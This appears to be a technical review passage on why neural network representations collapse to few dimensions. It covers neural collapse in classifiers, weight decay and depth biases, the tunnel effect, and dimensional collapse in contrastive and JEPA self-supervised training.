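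A more recent test points to a gradual loss of diversity in graph transformers, where every node attends to every other. In *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026), the standard network retained 51% of its initial representation diversity after 16 layers, even with residual connections and normalisation. A version whose heads could skip the averaging step retained 73%. Diversity is a different measure from average absolute correlation, so we can't use these results to decide between the two studies of GATs.

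### Whether the data matter

Under the rule for random layers, if the inputs have a low participation ratio, every later layer does too. Training could make the data matter in another way, if networks discard the directions that their task doesn't need. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) claim in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* to have found that networks do this.

The experiments used small networks with six residual blocks of 64 dimensions, trained to fill in missing symbols in artificial sequences of 16 symbol types. Each symbol was drawn at random, with probabilities that depended on the one before. This dependence faded within about 5 steps in one dataset and lasted for about 31 in the other. Effective rank here means the entropy effective rank, computed from the singular values of the uncentred activation matrix with one row per position.

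| Network | Effective rank at the input | Effective rank after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Short-memory data, before training | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Short-memory data, after training | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Long-memory data, after training | 11.2 | between about 8 and 11 |

Before training, effective rank barely fell across the six blocks, as expected for a shallow network with residual connections. After training, only the short-memory network collapsed. Its effective rank after the third block stayed near 8 for most of training, then fell suddenly to 3.4 in the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network compresses whatever is irrelevant to its predictions and preserves the rest.

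Haggi-Mani and Rish's set-up doesn't support that explanation. Their networks have no attention, so they process each position without any information from the others and can't use the memory in the sequence, as Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge. The training loss counts only the missing symbols, which enter the network as vectors of zeros. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the network represents visible symbols, but they computed the effective rank only on visible symbols.

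Other differences could explain the result. The short-memory data use the 16 symbols almost equally often, while a few symbols dominate the long-memory data, and the two networks started from different effective ranks. Because the activations are not centred, adding the same large vector to every symbol would also lower the effective rank without making the symbols harder to tell apart. The experiment shows that the same architecture can collapse on one dataset and not on another, but it does not establish the cause.

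## Why does training a classifier shrink the representation?

Classifiers are the best-documented case of training narrowing a representation. A network that sorts images into ten classes can end up with 512-dimensional vectors that vary in little more than nine directions, because nine directions are enough to place ten classes equally far apart.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets. They continued training long after the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly, and recorded the last hidden layer's activations. Four changes occurred together in this late phase, and they named the combination neural collapse:

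1. The vectors of training images from the same class converge on the mean of that class.
2. The class means, after subtraction of the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1).
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class mean.

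The shape in the second item is a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. If the classes have equal numbers of images, the K centred means sum to zero, so each is the negative of the sum of the others, and together they span K − 1 dimensions.

### What collapse does to the correlations

Once collapse is complete, the covariance matrix of a layer with d dimensions has only K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Standardising the columns can't raise the rank, so the participation ratio of the correlation matrix is at most K − 1. The identity that links this ratio to the mean squared correlation q then gives

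$$\frac{d}{1+(d-1)q} \le K-1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{d/(K-1) - 1}{d-1}.$$

For ten classes and 512 dimensions, q is at least 0.109, so the root-mean-square correlation is at least 0.33. The average absolute correlation a is also at least 0.109, because a is never less than q.

The bound on a is loose, because a layer comes close to it only if its dimensions form nine uncorrelated groups of identical copies. If each dimension responds to a single class, with about 51 dimensions per class, then dimensions for the same class correlate at 1, dimensions for different classes correlate at −1/9, and a is 0.20. If each dimension is a random mixture of the nine directions, a is about 0.27. That is also the noise floor for ten samples, because a collapsed layer has only ten distinct rows, however many images go through it.

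| Classes | Width | Directions left | Smallest possible q | Smallest root-mean-square correlation | a for random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 9 | 0.109 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 512 | 99 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 999 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Full collapse on 1,000 classes would therefore barely change a. A language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its layers, so the bound doesn't constrain it.

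Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and it may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. However, Galanti, György and Hutter had earlier found that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes.

The link between collapse and accuracy is also unsettled. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. Collapse isn't necessary for good accuracy, since reversible networks and networks with orthogonal weights have little capacity to collapse yet match the best standard networks, as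 Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*.

### The loss depends only on the class directions

The final classifier computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the last layer's dimensions, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between the scores. With K classes, at most K − 1 directions affect those differences, and moving a vector perpendicular to them leaves the loss unchanged. The network can therefore do without the other directions, but this doesn't explain why they shrink, because the loss has no gradient along them.

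A penalty on the length of the last-layer vectors would shrink the differences between images of the same class. The unconstrained features model, the standard theoretical treatment, lets the optimiser set each training image's last-layer vector directly. For fixed classifier weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of that vector, so replacing all the vectors in a class with their mean can't raise the average loss. It also lowers their average squared length by exactly the variance within the class. With any penalty on length, the best solution therefore has no variation within classes. In a real network, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, could act as an indirect penalty on length.

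Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) tested how many dimensions the task needs in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*. They froze fine-tuned networks, multiplied the final vectors by a random matrix to reduce their dimension, and trained a new linear classifier on the result.

| Network and task | Full width | Accuracy | Shortened width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 82.40% | 128 | 80.19% |
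| ViT-B/16, 100 ImageNet classes | 768 | 94.02% | 64 | 93.28% |
| BERT, sentence-pair classification | 768 | 83.74% | 64 | 83.64% |

The vision transformer separated 100 classes almost as well with 64 dimensions as with 768, so a good classifier can use fewer than K − 1 directions. But the test reduced the dimensions by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between points even when they are spread over many directions. It therefore shows that a narrow representation is enough for the task, but not that training had already produced one. The test also used only one random seed.

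### Weight decay and small batches

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, show how training can lower the rank of a weight matrix whatever the data. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1, and the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. With learning rate μ and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ and adds a new gradient term. After n steps,

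$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} + (\text{a matrix of rank at most } nB).$$

The first term decays exponentially, leaving a weighted sum of recent updates. If the norm of the weights has stabilized, the matrix is within relative distance ε of a matrix of rank at most $B\ln(2/\varepsilon)/(2\mu\lambda)$.

This limit doesn't grow with the width of the layer, but it is usually far larger than the width. With a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 3.8 million. To get it below the width, Galanti and colleagues needed a batch size of 6, a weight decay of 0.008, a layer of 10,000 dimensions and an ε of at least 0.3.

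Their experiments support the mechanism better than the bound does. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured the rank of each weight matrix by counting the singular values that exceeded a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on rank. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) again conclude that weight decay is essential in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*. Small batches may matter less, since *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* derives a low-rank bias for any stationary point of training with weight decay.

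These results concern weights, not activations. A weight matrix of rank r produces outputs in at most r directions, but a ReLU afterwards can spread them over more. The argument also gives no reason to expect K − 1 directions in particular, so weight decay may remove unused directions without determining which ones the network uses.

### A bias from depth

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh et al. (2021) argue that depth lowers effective rank both before and after training. They conjecture that in deeper networks a larger share of possible weight settings maps the data to few directions, so any search method is more likely to find such a setting. They measure the logarithm of the entropy effective rank on the matrix of cosine similarities between inputs.

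Linear networks make a clean test of the effect of depth, because extra layers don't let them represent anything new. After training on linear regression, deeper networks had a lower effective rank than shallow ones. The pattern held for gradient descent, Adam, a second-order method and an evolutionary search, all of which reached zero training loss. It also held when every network started from the low-rank weight distribution of a 32-layer network. In that comparison, though, the deepest networks didn't fully fit the training data, so some of their low rank may reflect incomplete learning.

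Huh and colleagues then used the effect to improve accuracy. They replaced each layer of a small convolutional network with a product of four matrices, which adds depth without adding capacity, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.0% to 63.5%. On ImageNet, using two matrices per layer raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet and 0.4 points for ResNet-18, but lowered it for ResNet-34 and deeper networks. Directly penalising effective rank raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the extra matrices probably helped through something other than low rank alone, such as faster optimisation.

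### Stretching the directions that affect the output

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, object that the unconstrained features model leaves out the training images and nearly all of the network. Their alternative starts from the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a layer. For each training example, they take the gradient of each output with respect to the layer's activation vector, multiply it by its own transpose, and sum over outputs, then average over examples. This d by d matrix is large along directions in which a small change moves the outputs, and zero along directions that have no effect.

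Earlier work found that in many trained networks the matrix $W^TW$ of a layer's weights is nearly proportional to the AGOP of the layer's inputs. Each layer then stretches the directions that affect the outputs and shrinks the others. The linear case shows why this leads to collapse. Let the columns of X be the examples and those of Y their labels, coded as a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If a linear predictor B fits the labels exactly, then BX = Y and its AGOP is $B^TB$. Multiplying the data by the square root of the AGOP changes their inner products to

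$$X^T B^T B X = Y^T Y,$$

which is 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 for any others. One step collapses each class to a point.

To test the idea without ordinary training, Beaglehole and colleagues built a network layer by layer. At each layer they fitted a kernel regression to the labels, multiplied the data by the square root of its AGOP and applied a random nonlinear map. After 18 layers, MNIST and CIFAR-10 images had nearly collapsed to their class means. The AGOP step produced all of the reduction in within-class variation, and the random map partly reversed it. In ordinary networks trained from small initial weights, multiplying by the weight matrices produced most of the reduction. This explains which directions the network keeps, but the explanation depends on the observed match between weights and AGOP, which is less reliable when the initial weights are large.

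### The tunnel effect

The representation starts to narrow well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. They attached a linear classifier, or probe, to every layer and recorded its accuracy. They also measured each layer's numerical rank, which is the number of singular values of the covariance matrix above a thousandth of the largest.

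Masarczyk and colleagues found that the networks they studied split into two parts. The early layers, the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, the tunnel, add little accuracy and compress the representation. They place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Dataset | Layer where the tunnel starts | Share of the network before it |
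|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 36% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 42% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 58% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 85% |

In the fully connected network and the VGG, numerical rank fell across the tunnel to about the number of classes, but it stayed higher in the ResNet. Making the fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but left the extractor and the numerical rank about the same. The final rank therefore seems to depend on the task rather than on depth.

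To test transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell along with numerical rank in later layers. Yet resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values badly hurt the network's performance, although shorter networks trained from scratch performed as well as the original if they had at least the extractor's capacity.

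### How general the tunnel is

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues suspected that small images and few classes had produced the tunnel effect. They trained 64 networks, mostly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and probed every layer on eight other datasets. They then calculated the accuracy of the layer just before the classifier as a percentage of the best layer's accuracy. This percentage averaged below 80% in 39 networks and between 80% and 90% in 13. Another 8 networks had weak tunnels, and 4 had practically none.

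The result depended heavily on the training data and the architecture. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. Increasing a VGG's depth from 11 to 17 layers lowered it from 89% to 69%. Removing the first two pooling steps, which shrink the image early in the network, raised it from 65% to 84%. With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, using more classes made the tunnel much weaker. Higher resolution, which Harun and colleagues emphasise, had only a small effect on this measure. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak.

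Neural collapse would predict this effect of class count, since it leaves more directions when there are more classes. But Harun and colleagues measured probe accuracy, not rank or correlation, so their results don't show how many directions their networks used.

The two groups also disagree about what the tunnel learns. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they attached the second tunnel to the first extractor, accuracy on the first task barely changed (from 92.0% to 92.5%), so the tunnel seemed independent of the task. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6%. The simplest explanation is that tunnels compress the representation in much the same way for any five classes, whereas with 50 classes the later layers still compute something specific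 to those classes.

### When the narrowing happens

Neural collapse occurs late in training, but much of the narrowing happens earlier. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues found that the numerical rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 gradient steps and stayed there.

Weight decay is too slow to explain the early drop. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 75 steps of decay shrink the initial weights by less than 1%. The gradients are a better candidate. For each example, backpropagation starts from a vector of K errors that sum to zero, so these vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. If the layers above a weight matrix were linear, its update would have rank at most K − 1 for any batch size, and a few large updates could outweigh the random initial weights. With ReLU layers this limit holds only approximately,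 and Masarczyk and colleagues leave the cause of the drop open.

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (July 2026) covers late training. Its networks had five hidden layers of 512 dimensions and were trained on MNIST for 200 epochs with cross-entropy, then with a squared-error loss until collapse, which came between epochs 335 and 360. In the three networks compared, numerical rank at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ fell from 105–138 at epoch 200 to 45–50 at collapse. The participation ratio was between 7 and 8 at both points, close to the limit of 9, so collapse mostly removed weak directions and kept the dominant ones that already existed.

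If the dimensions have similar variances, a participation ratio of 8 in a 512-dimensional layer means q is about 0.12, already above the minimum of 0.109 for a fully collapsed layer. The correlations were therefore probably high before collapse began. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from three small networks on an easy dataset. The earliest checkpoint is from epoch 200, so the results can't show when the core formed.

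The weak directions that remain can still hold information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The vectors first grouped by the original ten classes, then collapsed into five clusters, one per label. But the two original classes in each cluster stayed slightly apart, even after 1,000 epochs. The researchers split each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It reached 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all ten labels.

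## Why does self-supervised training leave dimensions unused?

Self-supervised representations narrow to fewer dimensions even though there are no classes to determine how many. The loss is lowest when two altered views of an image get the same vector, and each dimension that carries extra information gives the two vectors another way to differ. The network can avoid these differences by leaving dimensions empty or by filling them with copies of a few signals that the alterations don't change.

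### The matching loss and its trivial solutions

The simplest objective of this kind is the average squared distance between the outputs for two views, x₁ and x₂, of the same image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert^2,$$

where f is the encoder followed by the projector. Complete collapse brings this loss to zero, its minimum. The gradient is close to zero there as well, so training has almost no way out.

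Hua and colleagues used this loss when they compared untreated, rescaled and whitened projector outputs. With 128 outputs, the final loss was 0.00 for the untreated network, 7.01 for the rescaled one and 39.04 for the whitened one. The networks with lower loss had less accurate encoders.

A short calculation explains why rescaling produces a line. If output j has mean 0 and variance 1 in both views, its expected squared difference between views is 2 − 2ρ_j, where ρ_j is the correlation between its values in the two views. The loss is therefore

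$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{128} (2 - 2\rho_j).$$

Some signal in the images survives cropping and recolouring better than any other, and an output that carries it has the smallest possible term in the loss. Nothing in the loss stops all 128 outputs from carrying that same signal. Whitening prevents this by forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated, so they must also carry other signals, most of which match less well between views. By this formula, the average ρ_j was about 0.97 in the rescaled network and 0.85 in the whitened one, so the rescaled network reached a lower loss even though it had collapsed.

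The rescaling has to be strict. An ordinary batch normalisation layer follows the rescaling with a learnable scale for each dimension, and adding that scale lowered accuracy from 70.85% to 10.00%, which is chance for ten classes. The layer also adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, so an output with variance σ² ends up with variance σ²/(σ² + ε), which can still approach zero. With ε set to 0.1, far above the usual value, accuracy was 34.47%.

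### Whitening in groups

Whitening a batch requires an invertible covariance matrix, so 512 outputs need a batch of at least 513 images. Decorrelated batch normalisation, the whitening layer that Hua and colleagues used, works with smaller batches because it splits the outputs into groups and whitens each group separately. This also takes less computation.

Grouping does not limit the correlation between groups, so with 512 outputs in groups of 64, the network could make all eight groups identical. That would leave 448 directions empty, but the average absolute correlation a would be only 0.014, since each output would have seven copies among the other 511.

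Hua and colleagues closed the loophole by shuffling the outputs at random before whitening and restoring the order afterwards, so that any two outputs sometimes share a group. With 512 outputs and groups of 64, shuffling lowered a, raised the numerical rank and improved accuracy. They then compared fixed and shuffled groups on four datasets, after 200 epochs of training:

| Dataset | Fixed groups | Shuffled groups | Best other method |
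|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.32% | 89.50% | 89.02% (Barlow Twins) |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.49% | 62.95% | 62.84% (Barlow Twins) |
| STL-10 | 82.36% | 86.02% | 86.55% (SimSiam) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.37% | 45.96% | 45.33% (Barlow Twins) |

The other methods were SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam (a simplified BYOL) and Barlow Twins, which directly penalises correlation between outputs. Hua and colleagues retrained all four with the same projector and augmentations. Shuffling gained between 3 and 6.5 points over fixed groups, but its lead over the best of the other methods is too small to be reliable without repeated runs.

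Larger groups remove more correlation, but linear-evaluation accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.5% with groups of 16 to 88.8% with 64, then fell slightly to 88.3% with 128. Shuffled whitening failed to decorrelate the outputs when Hua and colleagues changed the loss from squared distance to cosine similarity, which makes the gradient of each output depend on all the others.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with shuffled groups reached 65.18% after 200 epochs, compared with 61.9% for SimCLR. Five of the ten published methods in the comparison did better, including the contrastive methods MoCo v2 (67.5%) and AdCo (68.6%). The ranking is rough because batch sizes differed and most of the figures came from earlier papers. Still, whitening the projector's output was not enough to match the best methods of the time.

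### Augmentation that varies more than the data

Jing and colleagues found that SimCLR's projector output collapses even though the loss pushes different images apart. About 30 of 128 singular values vanish, according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), a summary by two of the same researchers. Jing and colleagues derived two causes by analyzing linear networks.

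Start with a single layer, z = Wx, in which the second view x′ is x plus random noise. The contrastive loss for image i is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2/2} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2/2}}.$$

Let α_ij be the share of image j in the denominator, and α_ii the share of the image's own second view. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change as

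$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1),$$

$$\Sigma_0 = \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^T.$$

Σ₀ measures how much images differ from one another, and Σ₁ measures how much two views of the same image differ. If u is an eigenvector of Σ₀ − Σ₁ with eigenvalue κ, and the matrices stay fixed, then Wu, the weights along u, changes as $e^{\kappa t}$. In directions where images differ more than views, κ is positive and the weights grow. Where views differ more, κ is negative, so the weights decay towards zero and the output loses that direction.

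Because of the weights α, augmentation can make a direction collapse even if it causes less variance along that direction than the whole dataset has. For each image, the α_ij over the other images add up to 1 − α_ii, so both matrices give that image the same total weight. But α_ij is largest for the images whose vectors lie closest to z_i, so the changes caused by augmentation are compared mostly with differences between similar images. For example, if colour distortion changes an image's colours more than similar photos differ in colour, the layer will stop encoding colour.

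In a simulation with 16-dimensional data of equal variance in every direction, Jing and colleagues added noise to eight of the dimensions as augmentation. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of the weight matrix W vanished. They expect strong augmentation to cause collapse in nonlinear networks too, but under more complicated conditions that depend on the shape of the data and the capacity of the network. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) similarly argues that collapse in the projector depends on both the strength and the number of augmentations.

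### Weak directions that fall behind

With mild augmentation, κ is positive in every direction and a single linear layer keeps them all. A second layer changes this. Let z = W₂W₁x. Jing and colleagues prove that, during training, the output directions of W₁ line up with the input directions of W₂, in order of strength. The network then behaves like a set of separate channels. Each channel has one singular value from each matrix, σ₁ and σ₂, and these grow as

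$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \kappa\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \kappa\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2.$$

If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, the channel's overall strength s = σ₁σ₂ obeys ds/dt = 2κs². With one layer, the strength would obey ds/dt = κs.

The square makes a large difference. Suppose two channels have the same κ and start with strengths 1 and 0.1. In a single layer, when the strong channel has grown to 10, the weak one has grown to 1. With two layers, the solution is

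$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{1 - 2\kappa s_0 t},$$

and when the strong channel reaches 10 the weak one is still at 0.11. The ratio between them has gone from 10 to 91. Output variance goes with the square of the strength, so the ratio of variances has gone from 100 to about 8,300.

The weak channels grow so slowly in this process that they end up with a negligible share of the variance, even though no singular value shrinks. Small differences in the random starting weights can determine which channels those are. In simulations with 16 by 16 weight matrices, adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, with or without ReLU. The derivation uses no weight decay, so this effect is separate from the one Galanti and colleagues describe. It resembles the bias towards low rank that Huh and colleagues found in deep supervised networks, and probably isn't specific to contrastive learning.

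### What the projector absorbs

The projector's output collapses, but the encoder's output mostly doesn't, as long as there is a projector. Jing and colleagues measured what this protection is worth by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with different connections between encoder and loss:

| Between the encoder and the loss | Linear-evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5% |
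| Nothing, but the loss uses only some of the encoder's dimensions (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Linear projector | 61.1% |
| Linear projector restricted to rotations | 52.2% |
| Nothing | 51.5% |

A projector that only rotates the vectors is nearly useless, presumably because the encoder's last layer can learn any rotation itself. Jing and colleagues therefore argued that only the singular values of a linear projector matter, and that a fixed selection of dimensions can replace the projector. Their method, DirectCLR, applies the loss only to the first part of the 2,048-dimensional vector. The other dimensions still carry learned features, because a residual connection fills them from an earlier layer that receives gradients. A classifier given only the selected dimensions reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for one given the whole vector.

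The selected dimensions have to stay the same throughout training, since choosing them at random at every step gave 43.0%, worse than using no projector. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse.

Collapse seems to occur in whichever layer feeds the loss. Manna and colleagues compared SimCLR encoders trained with and without a projector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes. Without a projector, the singular values of the encoder's last layer dropped sharply, while those of the layer before it hardly changed. The last layer had begun to act as a projector, and some of its weights had shrunk almost to zero.

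To test whether those weights were the problem, they added a penalty that keeps the last layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal. Without a projector, this raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 45.82% to 46.82%, while applying the penalty to the whole encoder lowered accuracy to 44.68%. The one-point gain is small compared with the 15 points that a nonlinear projector added in Jing and colleagues' experiment, although the dataset and accuracy test differ. Weight shrinkage in the last layer is probably a minor part of what goes wrong without a projector.

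To study what information the projector removes, Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and compared the vectors of rotated copies of an image before and after the projector. The mean squared spread among the copies fell by a factor of about 22, from 0.0225 to 0.0010. A linear classifier reached 52.27% accuracy on the encoder's output and 37.55% on the projector's.

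This fits the idea that the projector becomes insensitive to the alterations so that the encoder doesn't have to. But the projector shrinks all distances, not just those between rotated copies. Squared distances between classes fell by a factor of about 15, so the projector was only slightly selective, and the difference in shrinkage is within the variation between images. The network was also weak compared with the SimCLR model that Hua and colleagues trained on the same dataset, which reached 86.96%.

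Chaudhry gives a reason why a linear projector protects the encoder less well than a nonlinear one. If a linear projector has k outputs, the loss depends on at most k directions of the encoder's output. Assuming that training slowly shrinks the other directions, the encoder's rank falls to at most k. A nonlinear projector can use different directions for different inputs, so this limit doesn't apply.

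The projector also holds information of its own. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, point out that two random crops of a photo often show different objects, such as a mug in one and food in the other. They estimate that this happens in about 15% of ImageNet crop pairs under standard settings. Matching such pairs should teach a network which objects appear together.

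To check, they cut single objects out of their backgrounds and measured how similar the network's vectors were for each pair of object types. They then tested whether pairs that often share a scene had more similar vectors. For the vision transformer trained with DINO, another self-supervised method, the rank correlation between similarity and sharing a scene was 0.09 at the encoder's output and 0.33 inside the projector. The projector's last layer usually did worse on this measure than its earlier ones. So the projector's narrow output isn't simply a degraded copy of the encoder's, though it is less useful for telling objects apart.

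An encoder output that uses more dimensions is not always better. In *AdaDim*, Kokilepersaud, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 for 2,000 epochs under VICReg, a method that penalises covariance between outputs. The number of directions in use grew in the outputs of both the encoder and the projector, but faster in the encoder's. When they compared 20 models trained on CIFAR-100, the most accurate did not have the highest entropy, their measure of how evenly the encoder's output fills its dimensions.

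### Predictive models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of an input and predicts a vector for the hidden part instead of its pixels or words. A context encoder processes the visible part, and a predictor uses the result to guess the vector that a second network, the target encoder, gives the hidden part. The target encoder is a slowly moving average of the context encoder and receives no gradient. The loss does not push the vectors of different inputs apart, and a constant output again makes it zero.

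De Melo Costa and colleagues worked out when a linear JEPA leaves the collapsed state. The idea is clearest with a single number for each part. Let w be the context encoder's weight, w̄ the target encoder's and g the predictor's. Let v be the variance of the visible input and c its covariance with the full input. Leaving out the masking of the target, training near zero follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -g^2 v\,w + g c\,\bar w, \qquad \frac{d\bar w}{dt} = \beta(w - \bar w).$$

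The first term makes w decay and the second makes it grow. If w̄ keeps up with w, growth wins when gc exceeds g²v, or when

$$\mu = \frac{c}{g v} > 1.$$

The full equations give the same condition for any positive β, so the speed of the target encoder affects how quickly a direction escapes collapse but not whether it does. Collapse is more likely when the initial predictor weight g is large or when the visible part provides little information about the whole.

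In a network with many dimensions, each combination of a data direction and a predictor direction has its own μ. The combinations with μ above 1 limit how many directions can grow out of the collapsed state. De Melo Costa and colleagues computed this limit for 810 small networks trained on three tabular datasets. The correlation between the limit and the entropy effective rank of the embedding matrix, computed from singular values, was 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

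As expected, among networks with linear encoders that received most of the input, going from small to large initial predictor weights cut the effective rank from 16.3 to 5.9 and the normalised test accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59. The training loss also fell, from 0.098 to 0.031, so lower loss again went with lower accuracy.

Their remedy, ResidualPred, starts the predictor close to the identity function, so that each position in the input initially attends only to itself. They tested it on I-JEPA, the image version of the architecture, in a short ImageNet run of 30 epochs with a small vision transformer. They also tried SIGReg, the penalty used in LeJEPA, which pushes the embeddings towards a round normal distribution. Effective rank has the same definition as before, and each figure is an average over five runs:

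| Model | Linear-evaluation accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2% | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| With ResidualPred | 31.7% | 189 |
| With both | 32.2% | 207 |

SIGReg and ResidualPred reached almost the same rank, but their accuracies were 2.5 points apart, so rank can't account for the whole gain. The theory covers only the first steps away from collapse in a linear network. When De Melo Costa and colleagues froze the new predictor at its starting values, the representation collapsed and the gain disappeared, so a good start wasn't enough and the predictor also had to learn. Training three times as long reduced the advantage.

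The activation function may also matter. Chaudhry proves that, under certain assumptions, a projector with smooth activations makes the collapsed state unstable, because the loss there curves downward in some direction and gradient descent moves away. Linear and ReLU projectors lack this negative curvature. Starting from a nearly collapsed ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, networks with a smooth activation recovered. ReLU networks stayed collapsed at small learning rates and showed signs of recovery only with batch normalisation or larger learning rates. Many successful methods use ReLU with batch normalisation, so smooth activations are one way out of collapse but not a requirement.

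### Predicting text

JEPA training has worked well on images, video and audio but hasn't become standard for text. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trace this to the squared-error loss. The best prediction under squared error is the average of all the possible targets, weighted by their probability. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{context}]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(z \mid \text{context})\big].$$

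A better predictor cannot remove the error that arises when several targets are plausible. Suppose two words fit a gap equally well and have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The best guess is halfway between them, with a squared error of 0.5. If both words had the same vector, the error would be zero. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by no longer distinguishing between plausible words. This incentive should be weaker for images, because the surroundings of a hidden patch usually leave fewer possibilities.

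This argument has a gap. The target encoder receives no gradient, so it can come to merge the two words only through the moving average. The linear analysis by De Melo Costa and colleagues suggests another route to the same outcome. If the context gives little information about the missing words, c is small, μ falls below 1, and the direction decays.

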